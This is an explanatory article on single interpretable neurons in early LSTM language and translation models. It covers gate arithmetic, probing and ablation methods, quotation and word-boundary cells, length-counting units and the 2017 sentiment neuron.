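# Single interpretable neurons in early neural language and translation models

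## Units, gates and what it takes to say that a neuron stands for something

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples. Hidden layers sit between the network's input and output, and each one is a list of numbers. One position in that list is called a unit or a neuron. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for a single dimension of the output of any part of a network.

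Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups found single units in text-processing networks whose values seemed to track one recognizable property of the text, such as whether it is inside a quotation, whether a product review is favourable, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Nobody designed these units; they emerged from training only for good predictions or translations. How much such a finding means depends on how these networks carry information from word to word and on which tests the unit has passed.

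### Predicting text and translating it

Most of these networks were language models. A language model takes in the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next item. The textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "Thanks for all the" and asks how likely the next word is to be "fish". During training, the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss. The correct answer at each step is the next word in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and a language model that develops a unit for sentiment or grammar does so without being explicitly taught either.

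The items can be words or single characters. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained character-level models on *War and Peace*, with a vocabulary of 87 symbols, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied a word-level model with a vocabulary of 50,000 in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). A character-level model also has to learn spelling, and a link between words that are ten words apart spans about fifty characters.

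All these networks were recurrent, meaning that they processed a text one item at a time and computed the hidden layer at each step from the current item and the previous hidden layer. Anything a network retained from earlier text had to pass through those hidden values, so it was reasonable to look for memory in particular units.

A neural translation system of the period joined two such networks. Teaching slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024) describe the arrangement. An encoder takes in the source sentence and produces a hidden vector for each word. The system derives a context, or summary of the input, from these vectors. The decoder starts from that context and generates the translation, which can differ in length from the source. The decoder is in effect a language model for the target language that also has access to the source sentence.

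According to Karpathy and colleagues, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network, were in use by 2015 for translation, speech recognition, handwriting and image captioning, but their inner workings were still poorly understood. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language work. They have no recurrent state and connect the positions of a text directly to one another. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) covers transformers in its first volume, on large language models, and recurrent networks in chapter 14, in the second volume.

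### One LSTM unit through four words

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) designed the LSTM to hold information over long stretches, and reported that it could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 time steps. Each unit has a memory value, the cell state C, and gates that control access to it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1. For a single unit at time step t, the two rules are:

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(Cₜ)

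The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory is kept. The candidate g, a number between −1 and 1, is the proposed new content, and the input gate i controls how much of it enters the memory. The function tanh squeezes the updated memory into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate o controls how much of the result appears in the hidden state h, which the rest of the network can use. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate later because the memory of the original design could grow without limit on a continuous stream of input.

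Suppose a unit in a word-level model tracks whether the current subject is singular (positive values) or plural (negative values), and the text is "she often thinks they want". The numbers below are invented, and the memory starts at 0.

| Word taken in | f | i | g | o | Cell state C | Hidden state h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.603 |
| often | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.709 | 0.549 |
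| thinks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.058 |
| they | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.743 | −0.568 |

At "she" the input gate is open, and the unit stores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At "often" the forget gate is open and the input gate is nearly closed, so the unit keeps nine tenths of the old value and adds only a tenth of the irrelevant candidate, which gives 0.729 − 0.02 = 0.709. The output gate is still open, because a verb may come next and its form depends on the subject. Once the verb "thinks" arrives, the output gate closes and the hidden state falls almost to zero, but the memory stays the same. At "they" the input gate opens again and the forget gate closes, so a plural value replaces the singular one.

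A forget gate of 0.9 works well enough over four words but not over forty. If nothing new is added, the unit loses a tenth of its remaining memory at each step, leaving about 12% after 20 steps. At 0.99, about 37% remains after 100 steps. A unit that carries information across a long sentence, or across several lines of characters, therefore needs a forget gate very close to 1 for most of the way.

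At "thinks", the unit's cell state is 0.668 and its hidden state is 0.058. A plot of the hidden state alone would wrongly suggest that the unit had lost the subject, when it still stores the subject in its cell state but has stopped outputting it. Karpathy and colleagues coloured their texts by the tanh of the cell state, while Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and the cell state separately.

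The network computes f, i, o and g for every unit from the current input and the previous hidden state of the whole layer, so a unit does not set its own gates. If the invented unit opens at pronouns and closes at adverbs, the information that distinguishes them comes from the input and from other units, which means that even a perfectly readable unit is only part of a larger mechanism.

### Local codes, distributed codes and grandmother cells

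The invented unit is convenient because the sign of one number gives the answer. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) named this arrangement a local representation, with one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity, and each element takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can distinguish ten things under a local code and up to 1,024 under a distributed one.

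Distributed codes are economical, and they also help a network generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The change in its connections also affects the similar pattern for gorillas, so the network generalises without an extra mechanism. Under a local code, the gorilla unit would stay the same, and a separate mechanism would have to apply the new information to gorillas. Pressure to generalise therefore favours distributed codes, which is why single readable units came as a surprise.

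Whether a code is local also depends on what it is taken to represent. Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, illustrates this with an older model of reading that has a layer of letter units. The word "time" activates four of these units, and each of them also takes part in many other words, so the layer is a local code for letters but a distributed code for words. Similarly, a unit can be a local code for whether the subject is singular or plural and a small part of a distributed code for the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues also include an intermediate case, distinguishing local, sparse and distributed storage by the fraction of active units that carry the information.

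Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a grandmother cell. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a lecture that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969. Lettvin told his students about a fictional surgeon who treated a patient troubled by his mother by removing the brain cells that encoded her, then turned to the cells that encode grandmothers. The joke became a working term but never got a fixed meaning. It was unclear, for example, whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Charles Gross's definition of it as a neuron that would respond "only to a specific, complex, and meaningful stimulus".

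The hardest part of saying that a neuron stands for something is showing that it responds only to that thing. The best-known candidate in the human brain responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts, it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate that a neuron in that region responds to between 50 and 150 different objects. They add that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to one thing without testing it on all possible things. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) avoids this problem by using an artificial network and a pattern task small enough for the experimenters to present every possible input. Nobody can test a unit on every possible text, so the claim that it responds to only one thing can be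 established only for the text it was tested on.

Lakretz and colleagues borrowed the nickname for their own units and for the sentiment unit that another group had found earlier. They use it for neurons, or sets of neurons, that code for specific information in a non-distributed way, which is a weaker and more testable claim than Gross's.

### Four kinds of evidence

Many discoveries start when an investigator runs text through the network, colours each character or word by the value of one unit, and looks for a pattern. Sajjad and colleagues call this method qualitative and subjective, and note that nobody can inspect every unit of a large network this way. They also mention a unit that seemed to respond to horse racing. When other researchers generated new sentences to maximise its value, they found that it responded to racing in general. A visible pattern in the coloured text does not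 show that the pattern holds in other text or that the network uses it.

Counting matches between a unit's activity and a property is better than judging them by eye. The researcher picks a threshold, marks every word at which the unit exceeds it, and compares those words with the ones that have the property. Raw accuracy can mislead, because if 90% of the words in a novel lie outside quotation marks, a unit that never crosses its threshold is 90% accurate as a quotation detector. One of the measures that Sajjad and colleagues describe avoids this by dividing the number of words in both groups by the number in at least one. If the unit is above threshold at 120 words, 100 words have the property and 90 are in both groups, the score is 90/130, or 0.69. Even a near-perfect score does not show that the unit follows this property rather than another that usually accompanies it. In most simple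 English sentences, for instance, the subject is also the last noun before the verb, so a unit that followed the latest noun would look like a subject unit until someone tested it on more complex sentences.

A probe extends the same test to many units. It is a simple classifier, typically a logistic regression, that takes the activations of the network as input and learns to predict a property from labelled examples:

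p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here p is the predicted probability that the property is present, and each h is the activation of one unit. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the network unchanged. With a single unit, p crosses 0.5 at h = −b/w, so a threshold is a probe with one input. With many units, researchers often judge each unit's importance by the size of its weight.

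That ranking depends partly on how researchers train the probe. An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, pushes most of them to zero and tends to leave a few standout units. An L2 penalty, which penalises their squares, spreads weight over groups of units that carry the same information. A unit with a small range also needs a large weight to have the same effect, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend normalising the activations first. Because a flexible enough probe can memorise its task, careful researchers train a second probe on a control task with arbitrary labels and compare the two. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the network uses it. Lakretz and colleagues criticised earlier probing work for this reason and turned to interventions on single units.

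The usual intervention is ablation, in which the investigator fixes one unit's activation at zero, reruns the test and measures the loss in performance, ideally repeating this for every other unit for comparison. A loss shows that the network relied on the unit, but not what information the unit carried. The absence of a loss is even harder to interpret, because another unit may hold a copy of the same information. Training often encourages such copies through dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training and so penalises dependence on any one of them. Removing units in groups would expose the copies, but a layer of 650 units already contains 210,925 pairs, and there are far too many larger groups to test them all. Zero is also not always a neutral value. For the invented subject unit, it lies halfway between singular and plural and erases the distinction, but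 for a unit that normally sits at 0.9, it may be a strong signal.

The most direct test of a unit's influence is to set its activation to a chosen value and observe the output. In the invented example, an investigator would change the cell state from 0.709 to −0.7 after "she often" and check whether "think" becomes more probable than "thinks". If it does, the unit can control the form of the verb, and the direction of the change fits the proposed meaning, which ablation alone cannot establish. The test does not show that the unit has this role in ordinary text, where other units may carry the same information and the forced value may never occur.

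## Early cells for quotation marks, word endings and sentence length

Karpathy and colleagues found their readable units by colouring text. They used two texts that differ sharply in how strictly they are structured. One was *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English prose. The other was about 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, full of brackets, indentation and comments. They trained LSTMs and two other kinds of recurrent network on each text, with one to three layers and up to about 1.3 million weights, and then examined the best LSTM for each.

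Karpathy and colleagues call a single LSTM unit a cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses that follow "if" in C code, or inside strings and comments. Another cell's value rose as the code became more deeply indented. A person could set the weights for such a cell by hand, but it was not known whether ordinary training on real text would find them. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration that it did.

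### A quotation cell written by hand

Plain text often uses the same straight mark to open and to close a quotation, so the character alone does not determine whether a quotation cell should switch on or off. The cell has to reverse whatever it currently holds. Let C = −1 mean "outside a quotation" and C = +1 mean "inside", and let x be 1 if the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise. The gates use the same function as a logistic probe, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). These invented weights are sufficient:

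f = σ(8 − 16x)

i = σ(−8 + 16x)

g = tanh(−4h)

o ≈ 1

Here h is the cell's own hidden state from the previous step. At an ordinary character, the forget gate is 0.9997 and the input gate is 0.0003, so the memory barely changes. At a quotation mark, the two values swap, and the cell replaces its old memory with the candidate g, which always has the opposite sign to h. The table shows the cell at each step through the text "Yes," and the space after it, starting from C = −1.

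| Character | f | i | g | Cell state C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening quotation mark | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Y | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.995 | 0.994 |
| e | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.995 | 0.993 |
| s | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.995 | 0.993 |
| comma | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.995 | 0.992 |
| closing quotation mark | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| space | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.995 | −0.994 |

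The layer that predicts the next character can use the cell's value, for example by making a quotation mark more probable after a comma when the value is positive. Better predictions lower the loss, so training can push a cell towards weights that produce this value.

A bracket cell is easier to build than a quotation-mark cell, because the opening and closing characters differ and the candidate can depend on the character alone. A line-length cell must reset to 1 at each line break and subtract a small amount at each character in between. Lines in the *War and Peace* file are about 70 characters long, so subtracting roughly 0.03 each time would bring the cell from 1 to −1 just as the next break is due.

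### 230 characters from a training window of 100

The quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage. They had trained the network by passing prediction errors back through at most 100 characters, so no training signal could directly link a closing mark to an opening mark 230 characters earlier. They hypothesised that such cells form on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

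The hand-written cell shows why this is plausible. Its weights implement the rule "keep the value until the next quotation mark", which doesn't mention length. Leakage limits the cell, but its value is still about 0.85 after 230 ordinary characters. Halving the 8 and 16 in the two gates to 4 and 8 lowers the forget gate to 0.982. The value then falls below 0.1 within 50 characters, leaving almost nothing for the closing mark to reverse.

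Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often gates sit near their limits. They counted a gate as left-saturated below 0.1 and right-saturated above 0.9, and recorded the fraction of the test text that each gate spent in either state. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. The paper describes the cells they control as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose very little. No forget gate stayed below 0.1 throughout, so no cell always discarded its previous state. No output gate was permanently open or closed. In the first layer, gates seldom came near either limit. The researchers saw this in all their models and could not explain it.

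These figures are consistent with long memory but do not establish it. A forget gate that stays at 0.91 counts as right-saturated, but its cell would lose a stored value well before the end of a long quotation.

Better evidence that the networks used distant text comes from a comparison with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The best LSTM had a loss of 1.082 on *War and Peace*, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model, and 0.840 against 0.889 on the Linux code. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks in the novel and whitespace and brackets in the code. For the closing brace, which ends a block of C code, Karpathy and colleagues sorted the cases by distance from the opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better when the braces were up to 20 characters apart. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank, so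 the network's memory for braces was fading at distances far shorter than the 230 characters of the quotation example.

The comparison concerns the whole network. Karpathy and colleagues' evidence for what individual cells do is visual. They did not ablate the line-length cell to see whether line breaks became harder to predict, or set the quotation cell by hand to see whether a closing mark became more likely.

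### How many cells were readable

In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells behaved in interesting and interpretable ways, and wrote that a large portion did nothing he could interpret. He did not say what criterion he used to count a cell as interpretable.

The post also includes examples from a model trained on Wikipedia's source text, where double square brackets mark a link. One neuron was active inside web addresses. Another turned on inside links, but only after the second opening bracket, so Karpathy suspected that a different neuron counted the opening brackets. A third changed almost linearly from the start to the end of a link. He called these conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is high-dimensional and largely distributed.

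Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) responded to this kind of evidence with the software described in *LSTMVis*. They wrote that earlier visual work had found some interpretable patterns "but also significant noise". The user selects a stretch of text, such as the inside of a bracket, and sets a threshold. The tool lists the units that exceed the threshold throughout that stretch, then searches a large body of text for other places where the same units are active together. If those places have nothing in common with the first, the user has a reason to drop their hypothesis about what the units track. This guards against reading too much into one well-chosen passage, but it still involves no intervention on the network.

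### Word endings, with and without spaces

In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) used the architecture from Karpathy's blog post to study what a character model learns about morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "drink" and "ing" in "drinking". Their model invented the word "indicatement" by attaching a real English suffix to a real verb. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on about seven million characters of English Wikipedia, keeping the spaces.

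They ran the training text through the network again and recorded the five places where each unit's activation was strongest. About 40 units, or 16%, had a pattern that looked meaningful to them. This is compatible with Karpathy's 5%, since a unit's five peaks can look alike even when its activation is erratic everywhere else. One unit responded to closing punctuation, and another to word beginnings likely to continue with "-ion" or "-ation", such as "accommoda".

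The unit that interested them most, which they named the word unit, tended to peak at the ends of words. It also peaked inside some longer words, after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". The unit may mark the end of a familiar string of letters, or it may only help to predict a space, the most common character in English text. A space-predicting unit would be much less interesting, because it would track a visible symbol rather than a linguistic unit.

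Kementchedjhieva and Lopez tested the second explanation by correlating the unit's activation with the probability that the model gave to a space as the next character. The correlation over the whole training set was 0.08, so a linear relation accounts for less than 1% of the variance. The unit also did not peak after a closing bracket, where a space is very likely. They concluded that the unit marks familiar strings, which are often followed by a suffix.

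The low correlation counts against the space explanation, but it also raises doubts about Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's own explanation. Most words in running text are followed by a space, so a unit that closely followed word endings should also correlate with the probability of a space. A value of 0.08 suggests that the unit also peaks at many other places or misses many word endings. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez illustrate the match with real word endings using a plot of one partial sentence and the five strongest contexts, which is too little evidence to judge how good the match is.

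A second experiment supports the link between words and morphemes at the level of the whole network. A separate recurrent network learned to mark morpheme boundaries in text encoded with the language model's learned weights. Its F1 score combines the share of marked boundaries that are correct and the share of real boundaries that it marks. F1 was 68.9 for boundaries that could also end a word, as in "drink+ing", but only 27.6 for those that could not, as in "dis+like". The system also split "antenna" after "ant". The language model seems to have learned morphemes mainly where they look like complete words.

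In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained character-level LSTMs on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with the spaces removed and punctuation kept, so predicting spaces could not explain why a unit tracked word endings. They sampled 10,000 positions, half at the last letter of a word, and correlated every unit with a variable that was 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere.

A few units stood out in each language, with the highest correlations reaching 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. Hahn and Baroni missed these units in an early version of the analysis because they required a correlation of at least 0.70, and they looked again only because a reviewer encouraged them to. Whether a network counts as having a boundary unit evidently depends a good deal on the threshold the investigator chooses.

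They next trained a classifier that applied a single threshold to the unit's activation, and compared it with a classifier that used the full hidden layer. One test used running text. A harder test used equal numbers of word ends and other positions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. No word in this test appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising words.

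| Language | Running text, one unit (F1) | Running text, full layer (F1) | New words, one unit (accuracy, %) | New words, full layer (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |

On running text, the best single unit scores within seven points of the full layer in every language. On new words the gap widens to 12.5 points in English, so other units carry much boundary information that the best unit lacks. In German one unit beats the full layer, probably because 1,000 training examples are plenty for fitting one threshold but few for fitting the full-layer classifier's roughly one thousand weights.

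Hahn and Baroni ran the same tests on plain recurrent networks, which have no gates. On running text, the full layer still scored between 85.0 and 91.5, but the best single unit reached only 65.6 to 71.3. The plain networks carried much of the same information but spread it across more units.

Hahn and Baroni examined the 30 word boundaries that the German unit most often missed. Of these, 24 fell inside common sequences of grammatical words, such as "bis zu" ("up to"), which a reader could reasonably treat as one item, and three fell inside city names such as "Los Angeles". The unit's false alarms often came after real parts of words, such as "haupt" ("main") in "Hauptstadt" ("capital city"), or after short words that also begin longer ones, such as "sie" ("she") in "sieben" ("seven"). The network processes letters from left to right, so at that point it cannot distinguish a complete "sie"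 from the start of "sieben". The researchers could not explain a few false alarms, including one after "rie".

The label "word-ending unit" is therefore convenient but slightly wrong, because the unit responds to the ends of frequent, reusable strings, most of which are words in running text. This agrees with what Kementchedjhieva and Lopez proposed for their own unit, and the evidence is much stronger because it comes from three languages and a million test positions. The evidence is still correlational, since Hahn and Baroni did not remove the unit, and their results don't show how much the network's predictions depended on it.

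### Counting down and up in a translation model

In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) looked for units that could explain why neural translations had about the same total length as human reference translations, even though nobody had built in a mechanism for length. Older statistical systems multiplied probabilities word by word, so long sentences scored worse than short ones, and engineers had to add a correction that rewarded length.

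Shi and colleagues first trained an encoder-decoder with four LSTM units to copy strings of the letters a and b, using 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters. The first unit acted as a counter. Its cell state fell by about 1 for each letter the encoder read, reaching −6.99 after a seven-letter string. The decoder started from that value, and the cell state rose by about 1 for each letter the decoder produced. When the value reached zero, the decoder emitted the end-of-string symbol.

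An LSTM unit cannot count in steps larger than 1, because neither its input gate nor its candidate can exceed 1 in size. A counter that moves by nearly 1 each time has its forget gate, input gate and candidate all close to their limits. The small shortfall adds up over long strings, and the system copied 28 b's as 27. On strings of up to 14 letters, it sometimes confused a and b but never got the length wrong.

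The other three units were harder to describe. The second recorded how many more b's than a's the string contained, plus 1 if the string ended in a. The third recorded how many a's came at the start. The fourth had no simple description, even though the network had only four units and the alphabet only two letters.

The full-scale model translated English into French. It had two layers of 1,000 units and was trained on about 12 million sentence pairs. It had no attention, the mechanism that gives a decoder access to each source position, so everything the decoder received about the source sentence, including its length, had to pass through the encoder's final state.

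Because 2,000 units are too many to search comfortably by eye, Shi and colleagues used linear regression. After each word of the test sentences, they recorded all the cell states and the number of words so far, which gave 143,379 observations. For each layer, they then fitted a weighted sum of the 1,000 cell states, like the one inside a probe, to predict the word count. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in length that the prediction accounts for. With all 1,000 units, R² was 0.990 in the first layer and 0.981 in the second. In the second layer, the best single unit, number 109, reached 0.894. They looked for good combinations with beam search, which builds sets one unit at a time and keeps several promising sets at each step. Units 109 and 334 together reached 0.936, and a set of seven reached 0.955. A few units therefore account for most of the variation in length,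 but unlike in the toy model, no single unit accounts for all of it.

A high R² with length is fairly easy to obtain, because the count rises by one at every word and any cell state that drifts steadily through a sentence will correlate with it, whatever the network uses that cell for. The decoder's behaviour is therefore important, and Shi and colleagues plotted units 109 and 334 through one complete translation. The two units behaved similarly but not identically, and the researchers concluded that each contributes part of the evidence for ending the sentence and that they are not a simple switch. Over the last steps, the probability of the end symbol rose from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ and then to 0.998.

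Part of that abruptness may come from the LSTM's output rule. When the output gate is open, the rest of the decoder receives tanh(C) rather than C, and tanh is nearly flat for large positive or negative values. For a counter like the one in the toy model, the output is −1.000 when seven letters remain, −0.995 when three remain, −0.762 when one remains and 0 at the end. It barely changes for most of the string, then rises sharply over the last two steps.

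### A counter with a known job

Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, found similar units in a task that requires counting. The network took in a sequence of fixed length and then had to name its middle word. The obvious solution is to count up to the middle and store the word there until the end. The network they examined had 100 units. It was trained on 300-word sequences of real English and performed perfectly on test sequences of random rare words.

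Using the regression method of Shi and colleagues, the whole cell state predicted the position with an R² of 0.998. Neuron 77 alone reached 0.919 and neuron 61 reached 0.901. In a plotted example, both rose in a straight line up to the middle word and then dropped almost to zero. That pattern would give an R² of only about 0.2 over the full sequence, so the reported figures presumably cover the steps up to the middle.

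The drop, together with the high R², is stronger evidence that these two units count than the R² alone. A cell that merely drifted with time would have kept rising, but these stopped exactly where the task no longer required a count. However, the drop is shown in only one plotted sequence, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the network failed without the two neurons.

Training data affected whether the solution emerged. With 50 units, networks trained on random words managed sequences of only 10, while those trained on real English managed 160. Extra units did not help the networks trained on random words. Liu and colleagues suggest that real text lets a network reduce its loss in approximate ways, for example by learning which words are frequent, before it finds the exact method, but they leave the question open.

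### Why counting units did not settle the length problem

If counting units keep the end symbol improbable until the right moment, a translation system should rate very short outputs as very unlikely. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) tested this expectation on transformers in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. Translation systems normally keep only a few candidate versions as they build a sentence. When the search kept 512, about half of the translations between English and German were empty, although the training data contained no empty translations.

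One cause is the multiplication of probabilities, which had also caused problems in older statistical systems. In a German-to-English model, an empty output had a log probability of about −9.4, or less than one in ten thousand. A correct 20-word translation averaged −0.51 per word, for a total of −10.2, so the empty output scored higher. Label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages a model from assigning too high a probability to the correct word, contributed to the problem. Without it, the correct translation averaged −0.40 per word and totaled −8.0, which was higher than the empty output's −8.9.

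The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same symbol. Because that symbol is correct at many lengths, the model also gives it some probability at lengths that never occurred in training, including zero. When Shi, Xiao and Knight gave each sentence length its own end symbol, the share of empty German-to-English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

These results do not refute the earlier account, because Transformers have no recurrent cell that could count in the way unit 109 appears to. They do limit its scope, because the same problem had been somewhat worse in LSTM translation systems. The counting units help explain why a system that builds a translation word by word stops at a sensible place, but they do not make it prefer a complete translation when a wider search also finds an empty one.

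## The sentiment unit of 2017: how it was found and what it did

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, in a network trained only to predict the next character. A short rule can compute whether a character is inside quotation marks or how many words have gone by, but not whether a review is favourable, because that depends on what the words mean together.

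Radford and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI found the unit unintentionally. They wanted a general numerical summary of a text that a simple classifier could use with few labelled examples. Summaries learned without labels had performed worse than models trained directly for each task, and they suspected that the training text was part of the reason. Researchers had trained one well-known method on books and then tested it on reviews of consumer goods, which have little in common with novels. So Radford and colleagues trained a large model on reviews.

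### A month of Amazon reviews

The model was trained on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, about 38 billion bytes without duplicates. It processed one byte at a time, and because the standard encoding stores a plain English letter as one byte, it was in effect a character-level model for English, like Karpathy's. Its single hidden layer had 4,096 units, sixteen times as many as the network in which Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found their word unit.

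Training went through the reviews once, in a million weight updates, each computed from 128 stretches of 256 bytes. Each update traced prediction errors back through at most 256 bytes, or three or four lines of text, but the hidden values carried over from one stretch to the next, so the network could retain information for longer. According to OpenAI's blog post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), training took a month on four graphics processors at 12,500 characters per second.

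The finished model had a loss of 1.12 bits per byte. Bits use base-2 logarithms, and on the natural-logarithm scale used for Karpathy's models the loss is 0.78. The model assigned the correct next byte a geometric average probability of about 0.46.

### A different transition for each character

Radford and colleagues trained smaller candidate models, compared their predictions, and chose the multiplicative LSTM, which learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, designed it so that each character could change how the network uses its previous hidden state.

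In an ordinary LSTM, each gate and the candidate start from a sum of two terms:

z = Wₓ xₜ + Wₕ hₜ₋₁

Here xₜ represents the current character and hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state of the whole layer. Each gate has its own pair of weight matrices, and a squashing function turns z into the gate's value. The multiplicative LSTM first computes an intermediate vector m, and m then takes the place of the previous hidden state:

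mₜ = (Wₘₓ xₜ) ⊙ (Wₘₕ hₜ₋₁)

z = Wₓ xₜ + Wₘ mₜ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors position by position. The rules for the cell state and the hidden state do not change.

If the previous hidden state contributes 0.5 to a gate, the current character in an ordinary LSTM can add 1, giving 1.5, but it would also add 1 if the contribution were −0.5. In the multiplicative version, the character also multiplies the previous state's contribution. A factor of 2 doubles it, 0 erases it and −1 reverses it. The same character can therefore raise or lower the gate's value, depending on what came before.

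An ordinary LSTM has four recurrent weight matrices, one for each gate and one for the candidate. The multiplicative version adds a fifth, which increases the number of recurrent weights by only a quarter. With 4,096 units, each matrix holds 16.8 million weights. The five together account for 83.9 million of the 86.2 million parameters listed in Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a port of the trained model.

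Krause and colleagues thought that the multiplicative LSTM would recover better after an unexpected character. They compared it with an ordinary two-layer LSTM on mostly English text mixed with markup. On the 10% of characters that were hardest to predict, their losses were similarly high, at 6.27 and 6.29 bits. On the characters immediately after those, the multiplicative LSTM had a loss of 2.26 bits and the ordinary one 2.48, a gap twice the average over the whole test.

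### How an L1 penalty exposed one unit

To classify a text, Radford and colleagues set the network's state to zero, ran the text through it and recorded all 4,096 cell states after the last byte. They then took the tanh of each value. A logistic probe then learned from labelled examples to predict whether the text was positive or negative. For these tests they gave the probe an L1 penalty, so training minimised

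J = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | hₖ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first sum runs over the labelled texts and measures how badly the probe predicts each label y from the recorded values h. The second runs over the 4,096 units and adds up the absolute values of their weights. The constant λ sets how much the second sum counts relative to the first.

The University of Edinburgh's *Sparsity and L1 regularization*, a course note, explains why the L1 penalty leaves many weights at exactly zero. Suppose a unit's weight is zero and raising it would reduce the prediction error at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 2, raising the weight by 0.01 reduces the error by 0.005 but adds 0.02 to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero. An L2 penalty of 2w² adds only 0.0002 for the same step, so the weight moves. L1 therefore gives a unit a nonzero weight only if doing so reduces the error at a rate greater than λ, while L2 adds almost no penalty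 for the first small step.

The L1 penalty also favors a single unit when several duplicate one another. Suppose unit A takes the values 1 and −1, unit B is a copy of A at half the size, and the probe needs a total input of 4 for a positive review. Giving A a weight of 4 adds a penalty of 4λ. Getting any of that input from B instead would increase the penalty, because B needs twice the weight for the same effect. The L1 probe therefore uses A alone, while an L2 probe would use both, with weights of 3.2 for A and 1.6 for B. A single large weight under L1 shows that one unit provides the information with the smallest penalty, but not that it is the only unit that contains it.

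Radford and colleagues noticed that L1 worked better than L2 when they had very few labelled examples, and they took this as a clue. They cited *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004), in which Ng proved that the number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs, while for an L2 probe it can grow in direct proportion to that number. Going from 64 irrelevant inputs to 4,096 multiplies their number by 64 but only doubles the logarithm. In one of Ng's simulations, with 100 training examples and a single relevant input, the L1 probe had a low error even with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 probe's error rose towards the 50% of random guessing.

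Ng's explanation also implies that the L1 probe's advantage with few labels was some evidence that sentiment sat on one unit or a few, and not merely somewhere in the layer. An L2 probe makes the same predictions if its inputs are rotated, mixing every unit with every other, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. Rotation does change the sum of absolute weights, so an L1 probe does best when the useful information lies along a few of the original units.

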